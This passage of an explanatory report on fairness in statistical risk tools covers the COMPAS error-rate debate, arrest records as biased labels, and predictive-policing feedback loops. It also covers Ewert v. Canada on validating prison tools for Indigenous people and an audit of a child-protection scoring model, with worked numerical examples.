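Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. For a group of N people, let p be the base rate, TPR the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend (1 minus the false discovery rate).

The tool correctly flags N × p × TPR people. For each of them it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

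FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.3 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 180 | 300 |
| All people flagged | 300 | 500 |
| People wrongly flagged | 120 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

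Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. Group B has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there. It therefore wrongly flags more people, out of a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

In Broward County, the base rate of recorded reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If we put the Black base rate into the formula and keep the white defendants' PPV and TPR, the white false positive rate rises from 23% to 38%. Given the difference in base rates, the formula therefore predicts much of the gap that ProPublica reported.

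The gap in false positive rates can still lead to unequal sentences. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives everyone with a high score the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With Broward County's rates and a range of 0 to 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than their white counterparts.

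### What the theorems rule out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that does not depend on a cutoff. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

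A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation holds for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's estimates.

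The two proofs show that a tool cannot meet all the criteria at once, but a court or a developer can still narrow a particular gap. In the worked example, a court could raise the cutoff for group B until the tool flagged 300 people instead of 500. If 200 of those 300 would reoffend, the false positive rate in group B falls from 40% to 20%, close to group A's 17%. But PPV in group B rises to 67%, so a flag no longer means quite the same thing in both groups, and the tool misses 100 more reoffenders.

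Chouldechova estimated that in Broward County, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping positive predictive value (PPV) equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a much wider range of error rates possible, and she suggests that allowing a difference may sometimes be the best choice. In the United States, openly setting a different cutoff for each race invites a claim of disparate treatment.

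A more accurate tool would narrow the gap without separate cutoffs. If PPV in the worked example rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to about 3% and 7%. Until prediction improves that much, someone has to decide which errors matter most, as Amsterdam later did when it chose a fairness metric for a welfare model.

### Arrest is a measure of policing too

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new offence. But police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that fairness tests may be misleading if the chance of being caught differs between groups.

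In a hypothetical example, a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 500 in each group reoffend. A tool flags 350 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others in each group, so its error rates are the same in both. Police then arrest 40% of the reoffenders in group A and 80% in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them, and arrest nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
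| True false positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate measured by arrests | 45% | 37% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 28% | 56% |

An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the tool is too harsh on group A, the lightly policed group. If the developer then refit the model to arrests, people in group B would get higher scores than people in group A for the same conduct. The new score would be calibrated for arrests, just as the hospital algorithm was calibrated for spending. Previous arrests are usually an input to the model as well, so unequal policing can affect the score twice.

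This weakens Northpointe's reply. If police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, equal rearrest rates at the same score imply that Black defendants with that score reoffend less. It also makes the base rates uncertain, so the two tests may not conflict. If police had arrested 80% of Black reoffenders in Broward County and 61% of white reoffenders, the recorded base rates of 51% and 39% would both correspond to a true rate of about 64%, and a score could pass every test without contradicting the theorems.

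A difference in detection of that size is plausible for drug offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possession at roughly twice the rate. Black people made up an estimated 12.5% of users of illegal drugs and 29% of drug arrests.

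### Feedback in predictive policing

Police departments also use software to predict where crime will happen. If the software learns from offences that patrols discover, its predictions help create its future training data.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of drug crime. Police have patrolled North more in the past, so they have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in South. Each week the software sends eight patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences and two to the other. Every patrol finds two offences a week wherever it goes, which adds 16 to North's record and 4 to South's.

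| Week | North | South | North's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| 10 | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| 50 | 860 | 240 | 78% |

North's share of the records approaches 80%, the same as its share of patrols, even though half the crime is in South. If patrols were instead divided in proportion to past records, North would get six and South four. The records would then stay at 60% and 40%, so new data would never correct the original imbalance.

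Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem in 2016 with police records of drug crime from Oakland, California. They applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a predictive policing product, and compared the areas it selected with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded offences clustered in neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents. The algorithm repeatedly selected those neighbourhoods, and Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Ugwudike's *Algorithms, policing, and race* describes the result as a self-reinforcing loop, in which heavier policing produces more records, which are then used to justify more policing. Lum and Isaac's study was a simulation, so it does not measure what happened in a city that acted on the algorithm's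 selections.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop mathematically as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. A draw from the urn decides where the next patrol goes, and each offence discovered adds a ball of that neighbourhood's colour. They also proposed corrections that police could apply to existing software without changing how it works internally. These basically account for how often patrols visited each place. In the example above, dividing discoveries by patrols gives two offences per patrol in both neighbourhoods, which shows they have the same amount of crime.

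The feedback is weaker where residents report most crimes themselves, since those reports do not depend on a patrol being nearby. Selective labels may cause a similar problem for recidivism scores, since defendants detained because of a high score have no chance to prove it wrong.

### The case for violent arrests

Some criminologists reply that the bias depends on the offence, and that arrests for violent crime are a fairly good guide to who commits it. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for drug possession. In surveys, victims of violence also describe offenders whose racial make-up roughly matches that of people arrested for it.

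Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this reply in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They used incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. These included 9,181 killings, 103,309 rapes, 101,133 robberies and about 3.3 million assaults. They calculated how often incidents of each type led to an arrest.

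Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mostly because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases overall. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

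If the same pattern held among people released by courts, violent arrests would understate reoffending by Black defendants more than by white defendants, the opposite of the bias in drug arrests. But the study covers only crimes that police knew about, and its records usually counted Hispanic people as white. The estimated effect of race also changed direction depending on which crimes the researchers included, so they do not treat violent arrests as an unbiased label.

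Papers also disagree about what earlier research found. Lantz and Wenger compared Black and white offenders who committed crimes together, so the circumstances were the same for both. Fogliato and colleagues report that the Black offenders in those pairs were slightly more likely to be arrested, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Lantz and Wenger for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence.

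Using only violent arrests would probably reduce the bias from drug enforcement, but it leaves much less data. In ProPublica's sample of 4,020 people for the violence score, only 652 had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. When COMPAS predicted violent reoffending, it was right 20% of the time. Arrest rates vary greatly between types of violent crime, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that a score trained on arrests could severely underestimate the risk from some people, such as sex offenders.

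### What a fairness constraint costs

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argued in August 2026 that fairness constraints can make a model less accurate at predicting arrests without making it less accurate at predicting crime. Their claim challenges critics who argue that the constraints make predictions less accurate and harm the public, because courts then release more people who go on to commit crimes.

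They first matched people in the COMPAS data on other recorded characteristics and found that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher. They say this comparison controls for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix don't include the number of previous arrests, so part of the difference may reflect longer records. They then fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS ratings. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high rating in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They interpret this increase as the model amplifying the bias.

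Next, the researchers required the model to flag equal shares of Black people and others. Accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. These figures appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, not how well either model predicted a new arrest. To test that, they used two-year arrest records for a test sample of 1,244 people.

| | No constraint | Equal selection rates |
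|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged (of 621) | 218 | 14 |
| Others flagged (of 623) | 82 | 9 |
| People flagged who had no new arrest | 90 | 3 |
| People not flagged who had a new arrest | 231 | 421 |

The constrained model reached near-equality by flagging almost nobody, and a court could get much the same result by not using the tool. Accuracy in predicting arrests also fell, from 73% to 59% for Black people and from 76% to 72% for others, so this test gives little support to the idea that a model can be made fair with little loss of accuracy.

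A second, more informative test used equalized odds as the constraint. The share of people with no new arrest who were wrongly flagged fell from 27% to 8% among Black people and from 10% to 3% among others. Accuracy in predicting arrests fell by one percentage point or less in each group. But accuracy counts every error equally, and the constrained model made a different mix of errors. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who had a new arrest. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. By those estimates, the constraint would do more harm than good if the arrest records were right.

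Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the records are biased and that a fairness constraint corrects for this. It does so only if it shifts predictions in the right direction, and by about the right amount, to offset the error in the labels. Equal selection rates would be a sensible correction if the groups reoffended at the same rate and only detection differed. The evidence makes that more plausible for drug crime than for violent crime, which is the risk the researchers say courts should care about. Their data contain no measure of undetected crime, so they can show that the constraint's drawback may be overstated, but not how large it is.

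### The mortgage replication

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai support their argument with an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications from 2019. The label was whether the lender had approved the application. A standard model widened the racial gap in the original decisions by more than 13%. The researchers then constrained the model to approve Black applicants and others at similar rates, which reduced the gap from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

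The constrained model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and 157,679 other applicants instead of 148,611. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, and by about 15 points for Black applicants. The false positive rate rose by 362%, and the average loan was 36% smaller.

A false positive here is an applicant whom the model approved but the lender had refused. The data do not show whether that person would have repaid. If lenders had refused good borrowers because of race, many of these false positives would correct past discrimination. If they had refused people who could not afford the loan, the constraint would lead to more defaults. The replication shows that the same kind of constraint reduces agreement with past decisions in another field, but it cannot show whether anyone would be harmed, or who.

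### Accuracy when the label is disputed

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded label. When the label is wrong more often for one group, a model's measured accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at its real task.

In the earlier example with unequal arrests, the tool correctly classified 70% of people in group A. Its accuracy measured by arrests was only 58%, because many reoffenders were never arrested. A developer could raise measured accuracy to 80% by flagging nobody in group A, since only 200 of its 1,000 members had a new arrest. But half of the group reoffended, so true accuracy would fall to 50%.

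A court that wants to know how much harm a fairness constraint would do therefore needs an estimate of how often police catch reoffenders in each group. Victim surveys can help estimate this for violence, and confidential surveys of drug use can help for drug offences, but neither follows the defendants a court has released. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation under several plausible detection rates. If the constraint looks harmful under all of them, the objection is strong. If the answer changes with the assumed rate, arrest records alone cannot settle the question.

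## Prison risk tools not validated for Indigenous people: Ewert v. Canada

The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the prisons for people serving two years or more, uses psychological and statistical tools to help decide how securely to hold each prisoner and whether to recommend parole. Indigenous people (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) are 4.5% of Canadian adults but 26.3% of new admissions to these prisons, according to figures that Ashley Kyne cites in *The Violence of Justice Policy* (2024) for the Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre.

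In 2000 Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, complained that nobody had shown that the Correctional Service of Canada's risk assessment tools worked for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the Service had broken the law by relying on five of these tools without checking whether they did. The judges found that the Service had known of a possible problem for years and had not investigated it, but they did not find that the tools were biased.

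### The five tools

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) | Assess psychopathy; prisons also use it to assess the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | Predict violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | Predict violent reoffending by people convicted of sexual offences |
| Static-99 | Predict sexual and violent reoffending |
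| Violence Risk Scale–Sex Offender version (VRS-SO) | Assess the risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

These are fixed scales rather than modern machine-learning models. For the PCL-R, an assessor gives a prisoner 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, such as superficial charm or early behavioural problems. A revised version of Static-99 has ten items, including age at release and earlier sexual offences, whose scores add up to a total between −3 and 12. A table of norms then converts the total into an expected rate of reoffending. Developers had designed and tested all five tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The VRAG and SORAG include the PCL-R score, so an error in that score carries over into both.

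Ewert is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, his account of the case, he reports that his first PCL-R assessment put him in the 100th percentile on the personality and emotion items, but only the 51st on the lifestyle and antisocial behaviour items. A 2013 study of Canadian prisoners found that only the lifestyle and antisocial items predicted reoffending. Ewert argued that the PCL-R had therefore greatly overstated his risk. But the study found the same pattern among non-Indigenous prisoners, which suggests that the PCL-R has a general weakness in predicting reoffending, not a cultural bias.

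### Eighteen years of complaints

Ewert began his challenge after reading in the manual for another tool, the Statistical Information on Recidivism scale, a warning that staff should not use it on Aboriginal offenders. He asked why the same warning did not apply to the PCL-R and the VRAG. The Service replied that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It promised to get an outside opinion but never did. In a 2003 email, one of its officials wrote that inappropriate use of such measures "artificially inflates need and risk ratings" for Aboriginal prisoners.

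The Service closed Ewert's grievance in 2005, saying it was reviewing its tools. Two courts then dismissed his case, in 2007 and 2008, partly because the review was still under way. When the case went to trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the Service had completed the review.

At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree because of cultural differences. He could not say how much, or whether the bias was tolerable. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools had no cultural bias. According to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, the judge gave her evidence little weight, partly because she had not disclosed her role in creating two of the tools.

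The judge ruled for Ewert and temporarily barred the Service from using the tools' results in his case. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2016 because Ewert had not proved that the tools were likely to produce false results for Indigenous people. Matychuk points out that Ewert now needed evidence that only the Service could produce.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The law that governs federal prisons requires the Service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered only record-keeping, so the Service had to record a test score correctly but did not have to check whether the score was valid. The majority disagreed because the statute covers "any information" about an offender, which includes a statement that the person is likely to commit another violent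 offence.

The majority also held that Ewert had to prove only that the Service had failed to take reasonable steps, rather than that the tools were inaccurate, as the appeal court had required. The evidence of that failure was strong. The Service had known of the concern since 2000, research was feasible, and it had already studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. The same statute requires the Service to respect cultural differences and respond to the special needs of Indigenous people. The majority read this as a direction to pursue equality in outcomes and not merely identical treatment.

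To keep using the tools, the Service had to at least research whether, and to what extent, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using the tools, modify them or limit how staff used them.

Ewert lost his claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. He argued that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was arbitrary, but Hart's evidence did not show, as this claim required, that their use had no rational connection to predicting risk. His equality claim failed because no evidence at trial showed that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. The judges noted that an inaccurate tool could also underestimate risk and endanger the public.

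The Court only declared that the Service had breached its duty. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert or prohibit the tools. It also did not order the Service to stop using them until someone validates them, although he describes the ruling that way.

Two judges dissented in part. They agreed with the majority about the Charter but thought "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record or courses taken. In their view, the Service had to keep accurate records of test scores but did not have to research the tests. They thought Ewert should have asked a court to review the particular decisions that relied on his scores, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary.

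### What validation requires

To validate a tool for a new population, researchers first test how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. They must also test calibration, because a tool can rank people well and still overstate their risk.

Suppose a developer sets a tool's norms using group A, and a prison then applies the tool to group B. Each group has 100 people at each score.

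| Score | Reoffend in group A | Reoffend in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 15 |
| High | 60 | 30 |

The AUC is 0.75 in group A and 0.70 in group B, so the tool ranks people fairly well in both. But a parole board using the norms would read a high score as a 60% risk, when the true figure in group B is 30%. A high scorer in group B is no more likely to reoffend than a medium scorer in group A. Separate norms for group B would correct this without changing any items on the tool. They would not help if the tool ranked people poorly, because a conversion table cannot separate reoffenders from others with the same score.

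Researchers also test whether each item means the same thing in both groups. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same level of the underlying trait have different chances of scoring on it because of their group. For a yes-or-no item to pass, this equation must hold at every level t of the trait:

P(item = yes | trait = t, group A) = P(item = yes | trait = t, group B)

Measurement invariance is the broader requirement that a whole scale relate to the trait it measures in the same way in each group. Suppose a scale adds 10 points for having no steady job, as a sign of irresponsibility. Group B lives where there is little work, so among equally irresponsible people, 60% in group B have no steady job, compared with 30% in group A. The item adds an average of 6 points in group B and 3 in group A for the same level of irresponsibility.

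Analysts cannot observe irresponsibility directly, so they usually compare people with the same total score on the other items. This can reveal one faulty item, but it works badly if most items share the fault, because the totals are then wrong too.

Item tests matter most for a scale like the PCL-R, which is supposed to measure a trait. For a tool designed only to forecast reoffending, tests of ranking and calibration are more direct. At the 2015 trial, Hart testified that nobody had completed the analyses needed to show that any of the five tools was free of cultural bias.

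### Later evidence on the tools

In response to the case, Lee, Hanson and Blais tested the revised Static-99 in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*. Hanson helped create the tool. They combined five Canadian samples of men who had committed sexual offences and whom officials had already classified as having high risk or needs. Of these men, 653 were Indigenous and 1,560 were white. Over five years, the AUC was 0.61 for Indigenous men and 0.70 for white men. Over ten years, it was 0.66 and 0.72.

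The researchers also fitted a curve for each group to estimate the rate of sexual reoffending at each score. The table compares the five-year rates from these curves with those in the published norms for high-risk men. The study reports the rates for a score of 2, and the rates for a score of 6 follow from its formulas.

| Score | Published norms | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 6% |
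| 6 | 26% | 20% | 17% |

At a score of 2, the norms were about right for Indigenous men and overstated the risk for white men, the opposite of the bias Ewert suspected. At a score of 6, where the tool rates a man's risk as well above average, the norms appear too high for both groups. That result is less certain because the differences in slope between the curves and the norms were within the margin of error. It still shows why researchers should check calibration at the scores where officials make decisions.

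In most of the data, reoffending means a new charge or conviction, so unequal policing could inflate the recorded reoffending rate for Indigenous people, as it can with arrests in the COMPAS data.

The items also predicted reoffending differently for white and Indigenous men. Older white men were less likely to reoffend than younger ones, but age made almost no difference among Indigenous men (AUC 0.51). A related tool, the Static-2002R, predicted which Indigenous men would reoffend within five years little better than chance (AUC 0.56), though only 173 had the necessary data.

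Studies that combine many samples are more favourable to the tools. In *Too risky to use, or too risky not to* (2024), Olver, Stockdale and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of 22 tools, covering 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others. Most tools predicted reoffending moderately well for Indigenous people, but often less well than for white people, especially if they relied on unchangeable facts such as criminal history. The PCL-R and the VRS-SO, two of the tools that Ewert challenged, were among the best predictors and showed some of the smallest differences between groups. Some of the researchers had helped create tools in the review.

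A later meta-analysis, *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025), covered 86,409 people in 45 studies of three families of tools, including the PCL scales. The median correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for white people, though results varied widely between studies. A correlation is also weak evidence of calibration. In the invented example above, a tool that doubled the apparent risk of everyone in group B still ranked them well.

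The 2024 review found the weakest predictions in two of the Service's intake assessments, the Static Factors Assessment and the Dynamic Factors Identification and Analysis. For Indigenous prisoners, the Service uses ratings from both to judge how likely someone is to return successfully to the community. For non-Indigenous men, it uses the Statistical Information on Recidivism scale instead of the dynamic factors rating. The Service had therefore stopped using that doubtful scale on Indigenous prisoners but relied on a dynamic factors rating that predicted poorly.

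### The Custody Rating Scale

In 2023 the Service published new tests of its Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of the five tools in the case. Staff use the scale when someone enters prison to help choose minimum, medium or maximum security. Five items, such as earlier prison incidents and alcohol or drug use, produce a score for adjustment to prison. Seven others, such as earlier convictions and sentence length, produce a score for security risk. To qualify for minimum security, a person must score no more than 85 for adjustment and no more than 63 for security risk.

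McKendy, Woodard and Keown checked whether Indigenous people with higher ratings on the Custody Rating Scale were more likely to be involved in prison incidents or found guilty of disciplinary charges. They reported on men in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) and on women in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023). Both studies covered admissions between April 2013 and March 2019 and analysed people starting a new sentence separately from those sent back to prison after a failed release.

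| | Indigenous men | Indigenous women |
|---|---|---|
| People starting a new sentence | 5,967 | 708 |
| Had an incident, rated minimum | 39% | 55% |
| Had an incident, rated medium | 68% | 74% |
| Had an incident, rated maximum | 93% | 91% |
| AUC for any incident | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| People sent back to prison | 2,023 | 290 |
| AUC for any incident | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The researchers concluded that the scale was valid for Indigenous people starting a sentence. It ranked them moderately well, but the outcome was a crude measure. An incident counted whether the prisoner had started it or was its victim, so correctly predicting that someone would be assaulted could count as evidence that the scale was valid. People with higher ratings also usually live in more secure prisons, where conditions may themselves produce more incidents and charges, a problem the report on women acknowledges.

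Staff can override the scale. It rated 21% of the men starting a sentence as maximum security, but staff placed only 12% there. For women, the final security level predicted incidents better than the scale alone, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.64. The researchers saw this as evidence that professional judgement improves the decision.

Neither report compares Indigenous prisoners with non-Indigenous prisoners who have the same rating, or tests whether individual items work the same way in both groups. Such tests could matter for "street stability", which counts towards both scores. About 94% of Indigenous women starting a sentence received points for it. If the item added 15 undeserved points to every Indigenous woman's security-risk score, every woman with a correct score between 49 and 63 would lose her place in minimum security. A study of ranking within one group cannot detect that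 error, because the women's order, and therefore the AUC of the total score, would stay the same.

### Items that record colonial policy

Critics argue that many items in the tools record the effects of colonisation. Lee and colleagues cite 2018 statistics in which 62% of Indigenous people had a high-school diploma, compared with 80% of others, and 52% had jobs, compared with 60.5%. They connect these gaps to residential schools, the reserve system and other policies meant to eliminate Indigenous cultures. In their samples, 72% of Indigenous men had an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence, compared with 45% of white men. Kyne describes a cycle in which colonialism creates the risk factors, the tools classify people as high-risk, and the prison system then subjects them to more colonial control.

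Defenders of the tools reply that these items still predict reoffending. Olver and colleagues found that substance abuse and low levels of education and employment were among the strongest predictors for Indigenous people. In the Static-99 samples, the items on general criminal history predicted sexual reoffending about equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.61.

Both arguments can be right. An unstable job history can result from unjust policy and still accurately indicate higher risk, which is an example of historical bias. Removing the item would hide that risk without reducing it. It is harder to decide whether a prison should respond to a high score with more help with work, addiction and release, or with tighter custody. The Supreme Court of Canada warned that a prisoner whose risk is overestimated may lose access to Indigenous programmes that require a low security rating.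 Olver and colleagues found that Indigenous people reoffended less if their risk had fallen through programmes combining mainstream and traditional healing, or if they had stronger cultural ties. A high rating that keeps someone out of such a programme may therefore contribute to the reoffending it predicts.

Ewert adds that the tools ignore this protective information. He says that at trial the Service acknowledged a study in which 2% of Indigenous prisoners who followed their Elders' traditional teachings reoffended. Prisoners who choose to follow those teachings may already be less likely to reoffend, so the figure does not measure how much the teachings reduce risk. The link could still improve predictions if other studies confirmed it.

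### Changes since the judgment

Kyne wrote in January 2024 that no risk tool then in use had been developed in a culturally responsive way. The Correctional Service of Canada's later plans mostly add to its existing tools. Its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes a guide, still in development, to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history, strengths and protective factors when they set a security level. The Service was also studying whether to combine changeable factors with fixed ones, and whether statistical cutoffs would predict better than staff ratings. It was setting up a circle of Elders, Indigenous researchers and community leaders to advise on research, and planned its first meeting in person for spring 2025.

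The Correctional Investigator, the federal prison ombudsman, recommended in its 2023–24 annual report that the Service communicate its progress on assessment tools and on research about Indigenous prisoners. The Service wrote the overview after that recommendation. An external academic panel had guided the Custody Rating Scale studies.

Ewert writes that lawyers have told him some of their Indigenous clients are still assessed with the disputed tools. He calls this contempt of court, but since the declaration did not ban the tools, a challenge would more likely depend on whether the Service has done enough research to meet its duty. The Service now has more evidence from the large reviews than it had in 2018, especially for the PCL-R and the VRS-SO. Those reviews do not settle whether a given score means the same risk for an Indigenous prisoner as for anyone else.

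Ewert wants Parliament to prohibit the use of the tools on Indigenous prisoners and have recognised Elders assess these prisoners instead, under a national Indigenous council. This would address his objection that the tools leave out culture. Researchers would still have to follow the prisoners after release to find out whether the Elders' assessments predicted reoffending more accurately than the tools.

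## Child protection scores and Indigenous children

Some governments use statistical models to help decide which families child protection workers should contact. One national system in Latin America scored 3.9 million children. Its developers deliberately left out Indigenous status, but the system still rated Indigenous children as high-risk more often than other children. Eticas, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finished an audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* in July 2026, without naming the country. They assume the system is still running.

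### A label chosen because it was predictable

The model combined 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with a suggested alert for every child in the top 5% of scores.

The model was trained to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family. Officials presented the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. This outcome was chosen over four others because the model could predict it best, although it was not the one closest to a violation of a child's rights.

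Predictability is a poor reason to choose separations as the label. The agency's decisions help produce them and its files supply some of the features, so the model can partly learn whom the agency already watches. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Some of that difference may reflect real danger, but it also means one contact with the agency can raise the scores of a whole family.

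Many children who suffer serious abuse or neglect never enter such a programme, because it has no free places, a judge decides against separation, or nobody reports the case. Suppose two children suffer the same abuse. One lives near an agency office and enters a programme, while the other lives in a remote Indigenous community that caseworkers seldom visit and does not enter one. The first appears in the training data as a case and the second as a child with no problem. Changing the label helped with the hospital algorithm, but no administrative label can cover children whose abuse the state never learns of.

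### Indigenous status excluded but still reflected in the scores

The auditors compared groups using Aequitas, a toolkit that expresses each group's result as a ratio to a reference group's. The ratio for high-risk predictions was 1.0 for Indigenous children and 0.78 for other children. Indigenous children were probably the reference group, since a reference group's ratio is always 1.0. If so, the model gave them high-risk predictions about 1.28 times as often as other children.

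Other variables can carry this difference. Scores rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell, and both can differ between Indigenous and other families. Suppose a model flags 8% of children in poor municipalities and 4% elsewhere, and uses no other information. If 60% of Indigenous children and 25% of others live in poor municipalities, the model flags these shares:

Indigenous children: 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 4% = 6.4%

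Other children: 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4% = 5.0%

The ratio is 5.0/6.4, or 0.78, the same as in the audit, although this model has no information about who is Indigenous.

The disparity is not enough to show that the scores were wrong, because the published findings do not include false positive rates for Indigenous children or how often the agency actually separated them from their families. If the agency separated them 1.28 times as often as other children, the scores would match the records, and the question would be whether those separations were justified. The model's variables did not include Indigenous status, so nobody could use them to monitor the gap. The auditors recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

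A low score can also be misleading, because it may reflect missing information rather than safety. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the agencies probably hold fewer records about them.

The system also scored children unlike any in its training data. The developers had left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents when they fitted and tested the model. For a child with no parental information, the model was missing 55 inputs, 40 about the mother and 15 about the father, and nobody had checked what a score meant in that case.

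### An AUC of 0.94 and a detection rate of 73%

The model ranked children very well by their risk of separation, with a reported AUC of 0.94. But childhood offices act on alerts, and at the alert threshold the model detected only 73% of the children who entered a programme.

Separation is also rare, at roughly 3 in 1,000 children. The table applies these figures to 100,000 children, with alerts for 5% of them.

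| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

A flagged child has a 4.4% chance of separation (219/5,000). This is about 15 times the average, so the list could help an office decide whom to visit first. But the model wrongly flags about 22 children for each one it flags correctly.

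Strictly speaking, AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of separation inflates it. AUC therefore does not measure the share of flags that are false alarms. If 30% of children entered a programme and the model kept the same detection and false positive rates, 87% of its flags would be correct instead of 4.4%, and the AUC could still be 0.94.

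A caseworker may also mistake the AUC of 0.94 for the share of predictions that are right, and decide that an unflagged child is safe. The auditors recommended giving caseworkers the detection rate instead. Caseworkers would also need to know how few flagged children go on to enter a programme.

### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In 2012 New Zealand's government proposed using official records to score children and referring those above a threshold to local teams, which could offer their families support. The economist Rhema Vaithianathan led the researchers who built the first model. The Ministry of Social Development then extended it to cover about 94% of newborns.

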